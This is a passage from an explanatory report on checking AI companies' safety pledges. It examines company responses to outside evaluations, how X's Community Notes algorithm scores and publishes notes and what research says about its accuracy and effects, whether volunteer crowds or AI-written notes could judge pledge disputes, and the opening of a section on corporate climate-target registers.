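One counterexample is enough to show that a law does not guarantee a prompt correction, but these six cases can't be used to estimate how often companies correct themselves. The Midas Project supplied four of them, and a watchdog has little reason to write about a company that quietly fixed a problem after one email. Promises that companies kept without dispute are also mostly missing.

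### A larger sample of company responses

The Belfer Center study avoids some of this selection by starting from outside evaluations rather than scandals. Casper, Singh and two colleagues extracted 1,120 distinct findings from the evaluation reports and classified 211 as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

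Companies publicly credited and fixed only 14% of the significant-risk findings, for example by changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented influence on government policy, and only one of those led to binding action.

The study missed any fixes that companies didn't announce. Companies also had little time to respond to the newest evaluations, which dated from August 2026, less than four months before the study came out. And an evaluation may not have caused the fix credited to it, since the company may have found the same flaw itself.

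An adverse finding also doesn't always mean a broken promise, since an evaluator can show that a model gives dangerous help with a weapon even if the company never pledged to prevent it. The study therefore doesn't measure how often companies correct broken pledges. It does suggest that the lack of specific public answers in The Midas Project's cases is not limited to one watchdog or to OpenAI. The researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the fixes. Even a short written answer to each finding would let outsiders tell which problems a company had fixed, disputed or never examined.

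## How does Community Notes reach a verdict, and how accurate is it?

When The Midas Project says a company broke a pledge and the company denies it, readers have to choose between two parties with a stake in the answer. A verdict backed by people who usually disagree with each other might be more convincing. X's Community Notes is the largest attempt so far to produce such verdicts. Twitter (now X) began testing it as Birdwatch in January 2021, then made the notes visible to all American users in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December. Meta has since replaced its American fact-checking programme with a similar system, and YouTube and TikTok have tried their own versions.

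Nearly all the published notes that experts have checked were accurate. Once a note appears, people repost the misleading post about half as often. But most notes appear after most of the post's spread has already happened, so they reduce its total reposts by much less.

### From a draft to a published note

New members start by rating other people's notes and can write their own only after they have helped five notes reach a verdict of helpful or not helpful, according to Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*. Since July 2025, people outside X have also been able to submit AI-written notes, which human members rate in the same way.

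A writer picks a post, says what is wrong with it and adds a short explanation, usually with a link to a source. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* lists the available labels, including factual errors, missing context, outdated information and unverified claims presented as fact.

At first only members can see the note, and its status is "Needs More Ratings". Other members rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and select their reasons. A program recalculates the scores every hour. If a note passes, X holds it back for a short preview period and then shows it to everyone, directly under the post, as "Currently Rated Helpful". The status can still change until two weeks after the writer submitted the note, when X usually locks it.

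The program works from records of who rated which note and how, so the members' own judgment is the only check on whether a note is true.

The program also filters raters. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper written inside Twitter, describes the original version. The program scored all the notes once, then calculated how often each rater's early ratings had matched the result. It dropped raters who matched less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many unhelpful notes, and scored everything again. This removed about half of the raters. This kind of filter keeps out careless people and vandals, but it could also remove someone who is often right when most others are wrong.

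### How the score works

The core of the system is a formula that predicts how each member will rate each note:

Predicted rating = overall mean + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean reflects how readily members call notes helpful, and a rater's generosity is how much more or less readily that person does so. A "helpful" rating from someone who gives it to almost every note therefore has little effect.

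Each rater and each note has a viewpoint, which is a positive or negative number. The formula multiplies the two, and the product raises the predicted rating if their signs match and lowers it if they differ. The note's helpfulness is the approval that the other terms in the formula don't explain, and X mainly uses this number to decide whether to publish the note.

The program searches for the set of numbers that best reproduces members' ratings, without being given any information about who is conservative or progressive. If one group keeps approving notes that another rejects, the two groups end up with numbers of opposite sign. On a network full of political argument, that division probably resembles party politics, but it could be any disagreement that runs through the ratings. Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second kind of viewpoint barely improved the predictions.

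Several combinations of numbers can fit the same ratings, so the program needs a way to choose between them. It picks the numbers that make this total as small as possible:

Sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (overall mean² + generosity² + helpfulness²) + 0.03 × (rater's viewpoint² + note's viewpoint²)

The first part penalizes bad predictions, and the other two penalize large numbers. The penalty is five times as heavy on helpfulness as on viewpoint, so if either could explain why people liked a note, the program mostly attributes it to viewpoint.

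Community Notes gives less weight to agreement between like-minded people. If fifty members who always agree with each other approve a note, you can't tell from their ratings whether they recognized a good note or just enjoyed it. If members who normally reject that sort of note also approve it, a shared viewpoint can't be the reason.

To be published, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5 (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). It must also meet other conditions, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. In the 2022 version, a note also needed at least five ratings, and one that scored −0.08 or lower became "Currently Rated Not Helpful". X now runs several variants of the model, some for newer regions, smaller languages and particular topics, so these figures describe the main one.

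### Four notes, scored by hand

Suppose the overall mean is 0.3 and every rater has a generosity of zero. Half of the raters have a viewpoint of +1 and half have −1. Without any information about a note, the formula predicts a rating of 0.3 from everyone.

Note A gets twenty ratings. All ten raters on the plus side find it helpful, and all ten on the minus side find it unhelpful. The first ten ratings are 0.7 above the prediction and the other ten are 0.3 below it, so the average surplus is 0.2. Without the penalties, the program would give the note a helpfulness of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.5, which fits both sides perfectly:

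Plus side: 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × 0.5) = 1

Minus side: 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0

Note B also gets twenty ratings, but nine of the ten raters on each side find it helpful. Its average rating is 0.9, which is 0.6 above the prediction, and its viewpoint is zero because the two sides agree.

The penalty then pulls helpfulness towards zero. Laprevotte calculates that it works like adding about nine imaginary ratings with no surplus at all. When the two sides are equally represented, a note with *k* real ratings therefore scores:

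Helpfulness = average surplus × *k* / (*k* + 9)

Note A: 0.2 × 20/29 ≈ 0.14

Note B: 0.6 × 20/29 ≈ 0.41

Note B just passes and note A falls well short. Two more notes show what else the formula does.

| Note | Helpful ratings, plus side | Helpful ratings, minus side | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.46 | No |
| B | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.41 | 0 | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |
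| C | 20 of 20 | No ratings | 0.11 | 0.54 | No |
| D | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.37 | 0 | Not yet |

Everyone who rated note C approved of it, but it has the lowest helpfulness score of the four notes. Its raters all came from one side, so the program could attribute their approval to either viewpoint or helpfulness, and attributing it to viewpoint carried a smaller penalty. A simple vote would have ranked note C above note B.

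Everyone on both sides liked note D, but ten ratings are too few to overcome the penalty. It would pass with two or three more ratings as good as the ones it has. Laprevotte estimates that about a third of the notes that fail only on helpfulness are in this position, and that many of them never get the extra ratings.

Laprevotte points out that the formula also has an odd side effect. One more rating of "helpful" from someone who shares the note's viewpoint can lower the note's score, because it adds evidence that the note's approval comes from shared viewpoint.

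Twitter's researchers tested this model against the rule it replaced, under which a note needed 84% of its ratings to be helpful. In a survey in December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by the old rule were 22% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the new kind of model, the reduction was 41%. Republicans rated the new model's choices about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

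The 41% figure is probably too high, because Wojcik and colleagues used that survey to pick the best of several methods, and the top scorer in such a comparison usually gets there partly by luck. In a larger survey the following April, the chosen model's notes reduced agreement by 26%, though that survey also had a lower threshold for including notes. The researchers worked for Twitter and were evaluating their own product. However, the company published the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the scoring, which they can't do for the AI Safety Index.

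### How accurate are ordinary people?

A system like this could fail even with a perfect formula if ordinary people are bad at judging what is true. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested how well they judge 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online each rated twenty articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. The researchers averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers from each side of politics.

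All three professional fact-checkers put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time. Their kappa was 0.38, compared with about 0.51 for the White House scorers, although the tasks were too different for a strict comparison. Pairs of fact-checkers had an average correlation of 0.62 in their accuracy ratings, where 1 would mean their ratings rose and fell together perfectly.

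Eight laypeople who knew which outlet had published the article reached a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.62 correlation between fact-checkers. With 22 laypeople, the correlation rose to 0.66. This comparison slightly overstates how well the crowd did, because an average of three experts is steadier than any one expert's rating. Against a single fact-checker, the correlation of 0.66 would fall to roughly 0.57. So 22 people who skimmed the headline agreed with a fact-checker nearly as well as another fact-checker did.

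Allen and colleagues also found that a crowd of 26, given one true article and one that was not, rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, but 74% to 78% for those on which they disagreed. Disputes over the wording of a safety pledge are often the kind of question that divides experts, where the crowd was less accurate.

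This experiment is better evidence for crowd verification in general than for Community Notes. The researchers paid the raters and chose which headlines each one rated. On X, volunteers choose which posts to annotate and tend to pick ones by people they disagree with. They also have to find a source and write an explanation, which is harder than rating a headline.

### How accurate are published notes?

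The most direct evidence comes from medicine. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, led by the computational epidemiologist John Ayers, looked for notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the year that began in December 2022. The Washington Times (2024) reported that they found 657 and that 97.5% of a random sample were entirely accurate. The sample had 205 notes, so about 200 were fully accurate, four were partly accurate and one was wrong. An infectious-disease doctor and a virologist were among the reviewers, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. (Other accounts round the main figure to 97% or 98%.)

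The sources cited in the notes were good, though not as good as the notes themselves. ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) reports that 49% of notes cited highly credible sources, 44% cited moderately credible ones and 7% cited sources of low credibility.

The reviewers checked 205 of the 657 notes, a large enough sample that chance matters little. If they had checked all 657, they would very likely have found at least 94% accurate. The topic is a bigger limitation, because doctors broadly agree about vaccines and a volunteer can find a health agency's page on most false claims within minutes. The result may not hold for subjects on which experts disagree or the evidence is private.

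The accuracy of notes also depends partly on reporting that others have already done. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that notes frequently rely on professional fact-checkers, Wikipedia and the news media. Stewart and colleagues cite a count in which only about 5% of English notes, and 7% of published ones, link to fact-checking organizations. But notes that cite a professional fact-check do better with raters. A Spanish fact-checking foundation found that X published 12% of them, compared with 8.3% of all notes.

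Community Notes can be accurate in this sense and still miss most false posts, because the measure doesn't count false posts that never get a note. X publishes only about 9% of the notes that members propose, and one analysis that Laprevotte cites found that 91% of posts with a proposed note never showed one. The share of all false posts that get a published note must be lower still, because many never attract a proposal.

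A high bar for publication keeps out bad notes but also many good ones. Wojcik and colleagues chose a high bar because they thought showing bad notes would damage the system's reputation more than leaving good ones unpublished.

### What a note does to a post

Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated how far posts would have spread without their notes. For each post with a note, they built a comparison from similar posts that had no visible note, and tracked both over time. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and likes by about 44%.

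Other studies have found similar effects. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024) used a database of about 285,000 notes and found that a note cut retweets by almost half, with a smaller effect on replies and quotes. During the pilot, Twitter randomly showed notes to some users and hid them from others, and those who could see the notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. A smaller effect is to be expected in the randomized test, because it measured only what each viewer did. When everyone can see a note, each person who decides not to share the post also keeps their followers from seeing it and resharing it.

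A public note also makes a post's author more likely to delete the post. Gao, Zhang and Rui measured this in *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* by comparing posts whose notes scored just above and just below the publication threshold. A post whose note scores 0.41 is probably very similar to one whose note scores 0.39, but the public sees only the first note. If authors delete noticeably more of the posts above the threshold, the public note is the likely cause.

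Researchers found that authors were 32% more likely to delete a post when its note was public than when it was hidden. The data covered 264,600 posts from the summer of 2024 and early 2025, according to University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*. Authors deleted their posts sooner when notes appeared sooner, and verified users were especially quick. The researchers concluded that authors mainly acted to protect their reputations. In INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, Rui summarized the finding as "transparency matters more than punishment". That goes further than the study, which didn't test any punishment.

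Estimates of how much public notes increase deletions vary a lot. Renault and colleagues put the increase at 80%. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), which also compared posts around the 0.40 line, found that the odds of deletion were 103% higher. Some of the difference arises because odds rise faster than probabilities. For example, if 20% of authors would have deleted their posts anyway, doubling the odds raises that to 33%, an increase of two-thirds. The studies also covered different periods. Both found that public notes lead to more deletions, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

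A user who deletes a corrected post does not necessarily post more carefully afterwards. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction. They compared users whose posts got a public note with similar users whose posts had notes that stayed hidden, and used a GPT model to judge how misleading the posts were.

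After a first public note, the number of original posts fell by 0.1%, with a margin of error of less than three percentage points either way. This is a fairly precise estimate of no effect on how much people post, at least over four weeks. The researchers also found no significant change in misleading posts.

The quarter of accounts that had been most misleading before the correction published 10.2% more posts afterwards and perhaps 8.3% more misleading ones, though the evidence for the second figure is weaker. Comparing many subgroups sometimes produces a difference by chance. This one held after a statistical adjustment for the fourteen characteristics tested, so it deserves some weight, but it needs to be replicated. A public correction seems able to get an author to withdraw a false statement without making them more truthful afterwards.

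### Why the roll-out seemed to change so little

Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) found no drop in engagement with misleading tweets after Community Notes rolled out in October 2022, although a drop would be expected if notes cut reposts nearly in half. Their paper, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, examined 30,267 English-language tweets.

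The researchers found that after the American roll-out, tweets with a helpful note got 35.5% fewer retweets, relative to other tweets that members had called misleading. Something other than the notes probably drove this decline, because the same test showed a 39.5% fall in retweets for tweets that members had marked as *not* misleading. Those tweets never had a public note, so the roll-out should not have affected them. Elon Musk took over Twitter that same month, and much about the platform was changing.

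When the researchers compared the noted tweets directly with the ones marked as not misleading, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They suggested that the notes came too late. After the worldwide launch, a published note took more than two days on average to appear, while a typical tweet gets half of its views in about 80 minutes, slightly less time than the fastest note in the dataset took to appear.

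These results don't contradict the 46% figure, because that figure covers only the reposts still to come when a note appears, while the roll-out study counted every retweet a post ever got. According to Laprevotte, notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. Suppose a false post would have got 1,000 reposts without a note:

| When the note appears | Reposts before the note | Reposts after it | Total | Reduction over the post's life |
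|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | 1,000 | None |
| After 80% of reposts | 800 | 108 instead of 200 | 908 | 9% |
| After 50% of reposts | 500 | 270 instead of 500 | 770 | 23% |
| After 10% of reposts | 100 | 486 instead of 900 | 586 | 41% |

The note is equally effective in every row where it appears, and only the timing differs. (The table assumes that a late note works as well as an early one, which may not be quite true.)

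The roll-out study was also too imprecise to detect a reduction of 9%. It estimated that retweets fell by about 17% after the American launch, relative to tweets marked as not misleading, but the data were compatible with anything from a 41% fall to an 18% rise. Chuai and colleagues correctly reported that they had found no evidence of an effect, but the study doesn't prove that Community Notes doesn't work.

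The researchers repeated the analysis for the fastest quarter of notes, which appeared within about fourteen hours, and still found no significant effect. This result is inconclusive because fourteen hours is late in the life of a tweet and the smaller sample made the estimate less precise.

The effect on misinformation across the platform is even smaller, because most misleading posts never get a public note. If notes appear on 9% of the posts for which members propose one, and each of those posts loses 9% of its reposts, total reposts fall by less than 1%. Members write more notes for accounts with many followers, so notes may tend to appear on the most popular posts. In that case, the reduction could be several times larger, but it would still be far below 46%.

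## Would a volunteer crowd check AI safety pledges?

Volunteers could probably do the simpler parts of checking AI safety pledges, such as noticing that a company has edited a page or confirming that a report lacks a promised section. They would have much more trouble deciding what a vague promise requires. Community Notes has hundreds of thousands of active raters, yet most of its notes don't get a verdict. Far fewer people follow AI companies' safety frameworks than follow politics or vaccines.

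### Harder claims get fewer ratings

In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) tested whether raters avoid difficult work. They collected 2,250 posts about vaccines, each with at least one proposed note that called it misleading. They showed the posts, without the notes, to 382 Americans recruited online. Two people scored each post for how believable it was and how hard it would be to fact-check.

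X had published a note on 9.3% of the posts that people thought easiest to check, but on only 5.0% of those they thought hardest. Writers had proposed as many notes for the hard posts, but notes at the hardest end of the scale got about 25 fewer ratings than notes at the easiest end. Most of that difference was in "helpful" ratings, and the number of "not helpful" ratings hardly changed. Only 4.6% of posts that were both believable and hard to check got a published note.

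"Laziness" may be a little unfair. Notes on the harder posts contained fewer links, and raters more often marked them as missing key points, so some probably deserved less support. Raters who skip a note because they don't understand the subject are also behaving responsibly, but the hard posts go uncorrected in both cases.

The difficulty scores were also very noisy, because two people barely agreed on how hard the same post was to check. Noise of this kind usually makes an effect look smaller, so the real gap may be larger.

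Raters would probably avoid hard claims about AI pledges too, though nobody has measured how much. A rater can look up most vaccine claims on a health agency's website. To judge the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a rater would have to read the relevant part of OpenAI's framework, find the admission on page 29 of the safety report, and decide what "long-range autonomy" means. Wack and colleagues chose vaccines partly because people care about them, and expect raters to avoid hard claims even more on less prominent subjects.

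A volunteer crowd could still work, partly because people who join a pledge tracker may enjoy reading policy documents, unlike most people who rate notes on X. A good note can also save them much of the work by quoting the disputed sentence, giving the page number and linking to a snapshot. Raters could then check the facts in a minute or two, although they would still have to interpret the sentence.

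### How many ratings a verdict needs

Note D in the earlier example failed even though all ten of its raters liked it. Laprevotte gives a general rule for how far a note's ratings must exceed the model's prediction, on average, when it has *k* of them:

Average surplus needed = 0.40 × (1 + 8.97 / *k*)

A note needs an average surplus of 0.44 if it has 100 ratings, 0.58 if it has 20, 0.76 if it has 10, and 1.12 if it has five. A "helpful" rating counts as only 1, so a note with five ratings has practically no chance.

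The earlier worked examples used an overall mean of 0.3, so a note has a surplus of 0.7 if everyone in a balanced group rates it "helpful". Under the same assumptions, the formula gives the number of ratings a note needs at each level of approval.

| Raters who find the note helpful | Average surplus | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 12 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 18 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 36 |
| 75% | 0.45 | 72 |
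| 70% | 0.40 | No number is enough |

A note about a disputed pledge could easily lose a fifth of its raters, and would then need 36 ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports a median of 37 ratings per note on X, excluding notes with fewer than five. A typical note would just meet the requirement, but a note about the wording of a safety framework would probably get fewer ratings.

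Greek-language notes show that a small community can have too few people to rate its notes. The median Greek note received 19 ratings, and X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, so the Greek notes weren't worse than others.

Waiting longer for ratings doesn't help much. Laprevotte looked at older notes that had high enough ratings but too few of them. About 44% of these notes got no more ratings from eligible raters after the first day, and 69% got none after the third.

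X has tried to reduce this problem. Since late 2025, it has used a newer model to publish some notes with fewer ratings after the main model has assessed them. A separate system for AI pledges could also set a lower threshold. Laprevotte's 8.97 is the penalty of 0.15 multiplied by about 60, apparently the average number of ratings per note. If notes in a new system averaged ten ratings, the same calculation would give 1.5, and a note with ten ratings would need a surplus of 0.46 instead of 0.76. The system would reach more verdicts, but each would depend on very few people's opinions.

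The total workload is also a problem. Four researchers produced the original scorecard, which took 480 judgments to grade sixteen companies on their White House commitments. If each judgment needed 18 ratings, volunteers would have to supply 8,640. At the 1.5 minutes per rating that Purnell (2026) assumes in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, this would take a manageable 216 hours. But if raters spent half an hour reading the relevant documents for each rating, it would take 4,320 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person.

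### Missing, late and reversed verdicts

X publishes roughly one note in ten, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* found that this share has broadly declined since May 2024. Very few of the rest get a negative verdict, and about 87% of all notes still have the status "Needs More Ratings".

If a pledge tracker had verdicts on only a tenth of its entries, readers might assume that an unmarked pledge had been kept, when nobody had decided either way. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in which warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones look more accurate. A tracker would at least need to show "not enough ratings" as clearly as "kept" or "broken".

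Delay is one of the worst weaknesses of Community Notes, but it would matter much less for checking safety pledges. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found that published notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. Laprevotte gives an average of 26 hours. Purnell reports a median of about six hours, but measures from when someone writes the note to its first verdict, good or bad. Any of these delays would be short for a complaint about a broken pledge, which can go unanswered for months.

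However, X only lets a note's status change for two weeks. That is too short for pledges like OpenAI's promise of computing power, which runs until July 2027. A pledge tracker would have to reconsider its verdicts when new evidence appears.

A volunteer-run tracker would also have to explain why its verdicts change. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status. Notes drew many new ratings once they were displayed. Raters who shared the writer's viewpoint became more supportive, while those with opposing viewpoints became more hostile. Notes on posts by influential users were especially likely to lose their status, so notes about well-known AI executives may be at risk too.

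Some of those reversals may have been improvements, since more people had looked at the note. But a reader who saw a pledge marked "broken" on Monday and no note on Friday would reasonably wonder whether the company had fixed the problem or its fans had voted the note down. The tracker should keep the old verdict, the new one and the ratings behind both.

### Who would do the rating

About 40,000 people a month write Community Notes on X, and about 605,000 write or rate them. The number of writers has been fairly stable since the second half of 2024, but new writers leave sooner than they used to. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* found that 40% of those who started in the second half of 2023 were still contributing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. It found no clear evidence that getting a first note published makes people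 more likely to write again.

A pledge tracker would have to replace its volunteers from a much smaller pool. It would also lose more each time one left, because a volunteer who has read several versions of a safety framework is much more useful than one reading it for the first time.

A small group of regulars would probably do most of the work, as they do in Community Notes on X. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters supplied 80% of ratings, and that the most active tenth were more politically one-sided than the rest. When they reran X's scoring code without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (about 3%) lost their published status.

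This doesn't show that those ten people judged badly, because many notes are just above the threshold and could fall below it if they lost a few ratings from anyone. Still, ten people out of 1.3 million had a noticeable effect, and ten regulars in a crowd of a few hundred could decide most of the verdicts.

Raters can also coordinate to manipulate which notes appear. Wack and colleagues summarize simulations by Truong and colleagues in which a coordinated group making up 5% to 20% of raters could completely suppress helpful notes on content it targeted. Laprevotte's tests suggest that blocking notes is much easier than promoting them. Without the rule changes Laprevotte proposes, one established account suppressed 24.4% of its targets, while five accounts together promoted only 4.0% of theirs.

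That difference favours whoever wants no verdict, which in a pledge dispute is usually the company. If 36 people rate a note, 20% is about seven. A large AI company has thousands of employees, many of whom sincerely believe it keeps its promises, so seven could turn up without any conspiracy. Critics can organize too, but these rules would make it harder for them to get a bad note published than for the company's supporters to block a good one.

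Volunteers also need sources to cite. Estimates of how many notes use professional fact-checks range from the roughly 5% of English notes mentioned earlier to the 33% that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite from other research. The estimates probably differ because researchers count different sources. AI pledges have no comparable fact-checking industry, so most notes would have to rely on METR, The Midas Project, SaferAI and a few journalists. If volunteers approved a note mainly because it linked to a watchdog's complaint, their verdict would add little to the complaint.

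### Political balance is the wrong kind of balance

The bridging algorithm uses ratings on every subject to identify who tends to disagree, and on X those disagreements are mostly about politics. Resolving a dispute over a pledge requires agreement between people who trust AI companies and people who don't, but both groups may include Democrats and Republicans.

Suppose twenty people rate a note accusing a company of breaking its word. Half are on the political left and half on the right, but all twenty are critics of the AI industry, and all find the note helpful. With the same assumptions as before, the note scores 0.7 × 20/29 ≈ 0.48 and passes easily. It counts as having broad agreement even though no supporter of the industry has rated it. If ten of the twenty had been supporters who rejected it, it would have failed, as note A did. The result depends on who rates the note, and the political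 scale wouldn't show that all the raters were critics of the industry.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one viewpoint scale is enough. They refitted X's basic model on 213 million ratings, this time giving each rater and note two viewpoint numbers. On later data, they compared how well models with different numbers of viewpoints predicted ratings withheld from fitting. The typical error was 0.377 with no viewpoint, 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two, and a third barely helped. Twitter's researchers had found almost no benefit from a second viewpoint in 2022, with far less data.

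The researchers interpret the main scale as left versus right. They interpret the additional scale as trust in institutions because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest from its centre. They also estimated raters' positions from their ratings on eight other topics and used these to predict ratings on COVID and Ukraine. Including the additional scale improved the predictions, so it seems to capture something about the raters as well as the topics. But the label is still a guess, because nobody asked the raters how much they trust institutions.

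Opinions about AI companies might follow this additional scale, but the direction isn't obvious. Someone who distrusts institutions could distrust OpenAI's account of its own tests, or the researchers and officials who criticize OpenAI. The study doesn't settle this. X published 21.7% of the notes in the study's "AI/tech" category, twice the overall rate, but the study's researchers found those notes with keywords such as "AI" and "deepfake", so many are probably about fake images, which are much easier to agree on than a safety framework.

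If attitudes to AI companies follow the additional scale, many notes about them would go unpublished. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the additional scale and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the scale to the model wouldn't get the divisive notes published, because their helpfulness scores were low with or without it. A pledge tracker's designer would do better to learn the viewpoints from ratings of AI disputes, but a new tracker would start with no such ratings.

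### Could AI writers do the reading?

AI could remove much of the effort that discourages raters. A model can search hundreds of pages for a promised section, quote the relevant passage and link to it within minutes. The AI-written notes already on X give some evidence of how raters respond.

Purnell analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 for the R Street Institute, a think tank. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them. X published 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Part of this gap is because about 18% of the human notes argued that a post was *not* misleading, and X doesn't display such notes. Leaving them out would raise the human rate to at most about 11%, still well below the AI rate.

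Purnell's preferred measure, the "verdict success rate", is less convincing because it leaves out notes that received no verdict. It is the share of notes rated helpful among those rated either helpful or not helpful. AI notes scored 88.8% and human notes 68.5%, but only 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes had received a verdict.

The notes without verdicts probably differ from those with them. Purnell's figures imply that a filter for notes supported mainly by one side had stopped about 15,500 AI notes, nearly half the total. If those counted as failures, the AI success rate would fall from 88.8% to 26%. Another 7,040 AI notes had too few ratings. Purnell estimates that 6,193 of these would succeed with enough ratings and calls the estimate conservative, but it is probably optimistic because raters tend to avoid notes on harder claims.

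All the AI notes included a link, and raters who disliked a note were less likely to call it biased or argumentative if an AI had written it. But the most common complaint, in about half of the "not helpful" ratings, was that the note wasn't needed. Some AI writers had fact-checked jokes. The equivalent on a pledge tracker would be many accurate notes about moved headings and loading indicators, all competing for the same volunteers' time.

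AI's role in writing notes has grown quickly. *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, a regularly updated chart, shows that AI wrote or helped write almost 59% of the published notes written around 5 May 2026, when its share peaked. Purnell's figure for the seven months to March was 13.9%, but it excluded notes that AI drafted and people refined. People still rate all the notes, so faster writing doesn't remove the shortage of raters.

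### When a company's model judges the company

AI note writers rely on models, and the best models come from the companies whose promises are in dispute. Purnell found that X has not disclosed who runs the AI accounts or which models they use, so a reader can't tell whether an OpenAI model drafted a note about OpenAI.

A company could train its model to favour the company's reading of a pledge. The model might also pick up that reading unintentionally, since the company has usually published more about its policies than anyone else. Using a competitor's model creates the opposite problem, because the competitor benefits if the company looks dishonest. A sensible tracker would name the model and its operator, publish the instructions it received, and give the same documents to models from several companies. If the models disagreed, people would have to read the relevant passage themselves.

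The conflict would be more serious if AI also supplied the ratings. Purnell proposes using AI raters with different political perspectives to help clear the backlog, and suggests labelling their ratings and giving them less weight than human ones. That might work for posts about celebrities, but political variety would be little protection when checking a pledge if all the raters ran on a model made by the accused company.

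X has a similar conflict of interest, because it belongs to the same company as xAI. Outsiders can check its scoring, but only with the latest release of the ratings, because X doesn't keep older releases online. Andreou and Sirivianos had 213 million usable ratings from the 14 June 2026 release, but the 5 July release contained only 56 million. If X's volunteers are going to judge other organizations' records, X should probably keep its old ratings online.

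### Which tasks to give a crowd

A crowd is most useful when one person can find the answer and others can confirm it quickly. The cases described earlier include tasks of this kind and some that are much less suitable for a crowd.

| Task | Example | Would a crowd help? |
|---|---|---|
| Spot an edit | Anthropic's deletion of White House commitments from a web page | Yes. One person has to notice, and saved copies confirm it |
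| Find a document | A framework on a little-known part of a company's website | Yes. One working link is enough |
| Confirm that something is missing | The risk tiers in OpenAI's safety reports | Usually, if several people search separately |
| Interpret ambiguous wording | Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards | Not much. Many people would have to read closely, and experts may disagree |
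| Judge private evidence | How much computing power OpenAI gave to safety research | No. More raters can't reveal the usage logs |

A bridging algorithm is mostly unnecessary for finding edits and documents. If 99 volunteers miss a deleted paragraph and one notices it and has a saved copy, that one is right. Volunteers already do similar work for web archives, and a tracker could ask them to submit a link and a quotation instead of voting.

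A small panel that publishes its reasons would probably judge ambiguous pledges better than a crowd would. The crowds in the headline experiment were less accurate on articles that divided professional fact-checkers, and adding raters won't make a badly written pledge clear. Volunteers could perhaps check the panel's quotations and suggest evidence it had missed. If a larger group does vote and splits 60 to 40, the tracker should publish the split so the company can see that its promise needs clearer wording. A "Needs More Ratings" label would suggest that the problem was too few raters.

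## What became of corporate climate targets when they fell due?

Companies have been making climate pledges for much longer than AI safety pledges, and many of the climate deadlines have passed. Among 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020, 61% reported meeting them and 8% reported falling short. The other 31% stopped mentioning the target without giving a result. The press and investors barely reacted to the failures.

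Someone has to keep a pledge on a list until it falls due, whether a panel or a crowd judges it. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a British charity, keeps such a list for climate targets. It checks each target against a detailed standard before approving it, but so far it has left companies to report their own results.

### How the register works

A company usually joins SBTi by publicly committing to set an emissions target in line with the Paris Agreement. It then has 24 months to submit the target. SBTi reviews it, may ask for changes, and publishes it after approval. *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (Kaspereit, 2025) points out that the public can see only the initial commitment and the published target.

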